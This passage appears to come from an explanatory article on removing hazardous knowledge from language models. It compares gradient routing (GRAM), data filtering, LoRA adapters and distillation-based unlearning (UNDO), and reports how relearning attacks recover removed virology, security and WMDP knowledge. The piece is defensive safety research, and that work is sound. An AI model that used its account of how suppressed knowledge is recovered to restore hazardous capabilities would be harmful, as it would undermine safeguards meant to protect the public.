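In the second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The training data also included about 40 million tokens each on virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each module had 49 million weights. GRAM again removed subjects about as well as filtering, with little effect on general text, and further training mostly reversed the effect of MaxEnt.

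Because each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run gives 16 configurations. Roland and colleagues compared five of these (no modules, and each module alone) with filtered models. When they switched on all four modules, a combination the model had never trained with, it predicted virology text as well as it did with the virology module alone. LoRA adapters, by contrast, interfered with one another when combined. Training 16 filtered versions of Llama 3.1 405B would cost nearly $1 billion at the earlier estimate of $61 million each, while GRAM would need one run costing about $61 million.

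The third experiment repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to five billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and larger models had lower ratios on the removed subjects. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which carry over to any subject, while large ones learn more that is specific to virology. However, the ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size. They add in their blog post that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, which matters more for misuse.

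The evidence is also weaker for the two largest model sizes, which had only one run each. At five billion weights, GRAM did unexpectedly well on retained virology because the researchers had changed how they combined gradients from different pieces of a batch. The same change in a model with 200 million weights raised the ratio on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11, so GRAM is sensitive to details of the training code.

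### How strong the case for GRAM is

LoRA matched GRAM in most of the realistic tests, and it is simpler. A developer trains one model on filtered data and then trains a small adapter for each sensitive subject. GRAM's advantage was clearest when the researchers removed half of the labels from the training data of a 400-million-weight model. For filtering and LoRA, they treated the unlabeled text as general text. With every module deleted, GRAM had a ratio of 0.60 on the sensitive subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering and LoRA. It was slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

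This test probably exaggerates the advantage in practice. The keyword filter in *Deep Ignorance* missed very few hazardous documents, far fewer than half. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering can withstand noisy labels if the developer spends enough compute on pretraining. But Roland and colleagues hid labels at random, and a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document. If it misses every text in some unusual style, the module may have had nothing similar to learn from, and absorption may be weaker. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

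The relearning test was also mild, using about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge, as with filtering. There are also stronger methods than MaxEnt to compare against. Xiao and colleagues' best combination kept scores on hazardous questions near the guessing rate after relearning, though nobody has compared it with GRAM on the same model.

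All of GRAM's scores measure how well a model predicts the next word, so a ratio of 0.60 does not show whether the model can answer a virologist's questions. The models were also too small for a test like WMDP to show much. The effect of training a GRAM model to follow instructions is unknown, and it might spread the separated knowledge or hide it again. Like a filtered model, a model without its virology module could probably still use a virology paper pasted into the prompt. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

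Many large models already use a mixture-of-experts design, in which parts called experts switch on for only some tokens. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into experts that can be removed.

### Why a new model can lose what the old one hides

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the next-token probabilities of another, the teacher. Companies mostly use it to make small, cheap models from large ones. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses it to make unlearning last.

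The researchers first asked whether making a model behave exactly like a retrained one is enough to remove knowledge. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the English-only model on text in both languages, until the two agreed almost perfectly. Yet when they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

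A third model started from random weights and learned from the same English-only teacher. It matched the teacher's answers just as well, but it learned Korean only about as fast as the teacher did. The result was the same for arithmetic, where the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Two models can therefore give the same answers but differ greatly in what their weights hold, depending on the weights they started from.

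A toy model shows why distillation can remove knowledge that unlearning only suppresses. Suppose a model stores three facts as the numbers 3, 5 and 8, and multiplies each by a shared gate g before answering. Unlearning sets g to 0, so every answer is 0. An attacker who retrains the model on the first fact can push g back to 1, which also restores the other two facts. A student distilled from the unlearned model is trained only on the zeros. It may learn its own gate or store zeros, but nothing in its training contains 3, 5 or 8.

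In practice, developers don't have a retrained model to use as the teacher, because if they did they would use that model directly. Lee and colleagues therefore made the teachers with ordinary unlearning methods (gradient difference, MaxEnt and RMU) and trained fresh students on their outputs. The students relearned the removed knowledge much more slowly than the teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data.

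A student also inherits its teacher's faults. In the arithmetic test, MaxEnt left the teacher with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. RMU left the teacher with 62% and 6.8%, and the student trained on that teacher's outputs was less resistant to relearning.

### Paying for part of a new model

Training a fresh student costs about as much as retraining. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (unlearn, noise, distill on outputs), which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

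θ_perturbed = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N,

where θ_suppressed stands for the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise of the kind used to start a new network, and β scales the noise. If α is 0, nothing changes. If α and β are both 1, the student starts from scratch. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 that meets a noise value of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35. Most of the damage comes from shrinking the old weights, and Lee and colleagues found that β mattered much less than α.

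The developer then trains the damaged model on the unlearned model's outputs until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on retained material. A higher α destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but the model then takes longer to repair. An α of 0.2 noticeably slowed relearning of Korean, while multiplication and division required at least 0.55.

At UNDO's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. Lee and colleagues measure compute in training steps, but a distillation step takes more computation than an ordinary one because the teacher also processes the text. If the two models are the same size, this adds about two operations per weight and token to the usual six, which would raise the range to roughly 80–107% of the compute for retraining. For Llama 3.1 405B, the cost would be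 $49 million to $65 million.

The saving in labels is more convincing. UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, which was enough to unlearn the subject in the teacher. Filtering requires classifying every document, although the filter in *Deep Ignorance* did this with little compute. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *distillation robustifies unlearning* argues that distilling an unlearned model is much like filtering with a classifier hidden inside the teacher, which recognizes harmful text and responds with noise. The commenter suspects there are more efficient ways to get the same effect, and calls the UNDO results underwhelming.

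The results were also weaker on a real pretrained model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO with α = 0.25 to Gemma-2-2B to try to remove the hazardous knowledge in WMDP. UNDO made the model more resistant to seven kinds of relearning attack than MaxEnt or RMU alone did, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between durability and general ability. The researchers attribute the weaker results to too little repair, because they distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much training a large model would need.

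### Later work on distillation

*DUET* (2026) uses a teacher that is given an instruction before each question but has not unlearned anything. On 500 questions about Harry Potter, the instruction lowered the teacher's score from 40.0 to 4.5, but a prompt designed to reverse it brought the score back to 37.6. A model distilled from this teacher kept a low score under the same attack. That test used prompts rather than further training, so it does not establish that the weights have lost the knowledge.

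A second line of research, on subliminal learning, raises a possible problem. In subliminal learning, a student picks up something from its teacher through unrelated text. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher trained to predict sets of four numbers. A student trained only on the probabilities the teacher gave when continuing short lists of words acquired part of the numerical skill. On a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the teacher scored 0.92 and the student 0.38. A student trained on the words the teacher wrote, without the probabilities, scored 0. Distillation after unlearning also relies on the teacher's probabilities, so hidden knowledge might pass to the student in the same way.

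The danger seems smaller for a student that starts from random weights. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyzes the standard setting, in which the teacher and student start from the same weights, but a randomly initialized student shares none of its teacher's. Lee and colleagues' randomly initialized students also relearned slowly, so probably not much knowledge had leaked. UNDO's students keep a scaled-down copy of the teacher's weights, so they may be more exposed, particularly at a low α.

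### What a developer has to decide beforehand

GRAM cannot be applied to an existing model without retraining it. The developer must also choose the categories before training and label at least some of the text in each. If a company with modules for virology and computer security later finds that its model is too helpful with chemical weapons, it has no module to delete for that subject. The same problem arises if a person asks for the removal of an address that nobody had labeled. Roland and colleagues mention a similar method by Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan that isolates many individual facts. It would suit such requests better, but it must also be applied during training.

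Deleting a module takes almost no compute, and one model can serve users with different permissions. A developer can also publish the weights without the sensitive modules. Anyone who downloads them would have to teach the model the removed subject, as they would with a model trained on filtered data.

Distillation works on a finished model, so the developer can choose which subject to remove after discovering a problem. But it requires a large amount of text and much of the compute of a training run, and each new combination of removed subjects requires training a separate student model. This is too expensive for individual deletion requests, so distillation is reasonable mainly for removing a serious hazard or handling many requests together.

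Lee and colleagues point out that a company already planning to distill its large model into a smaller one can unlearn the subject in the large model first and get a more durable removal for little extra money. Only the small model loses the knowledge, so the company has to keep the original large model private or restrict who can use it.
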